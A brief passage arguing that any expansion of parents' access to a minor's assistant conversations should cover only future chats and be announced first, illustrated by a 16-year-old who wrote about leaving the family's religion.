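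Any change that gives parents more access should apply only to later conversations, and the assistant should announce it before the minor types anything else. Otherwise, if the company promised a 16-year-old privacy and they wrote about leaving the family's religion, an update could let their parents read what they wrote.
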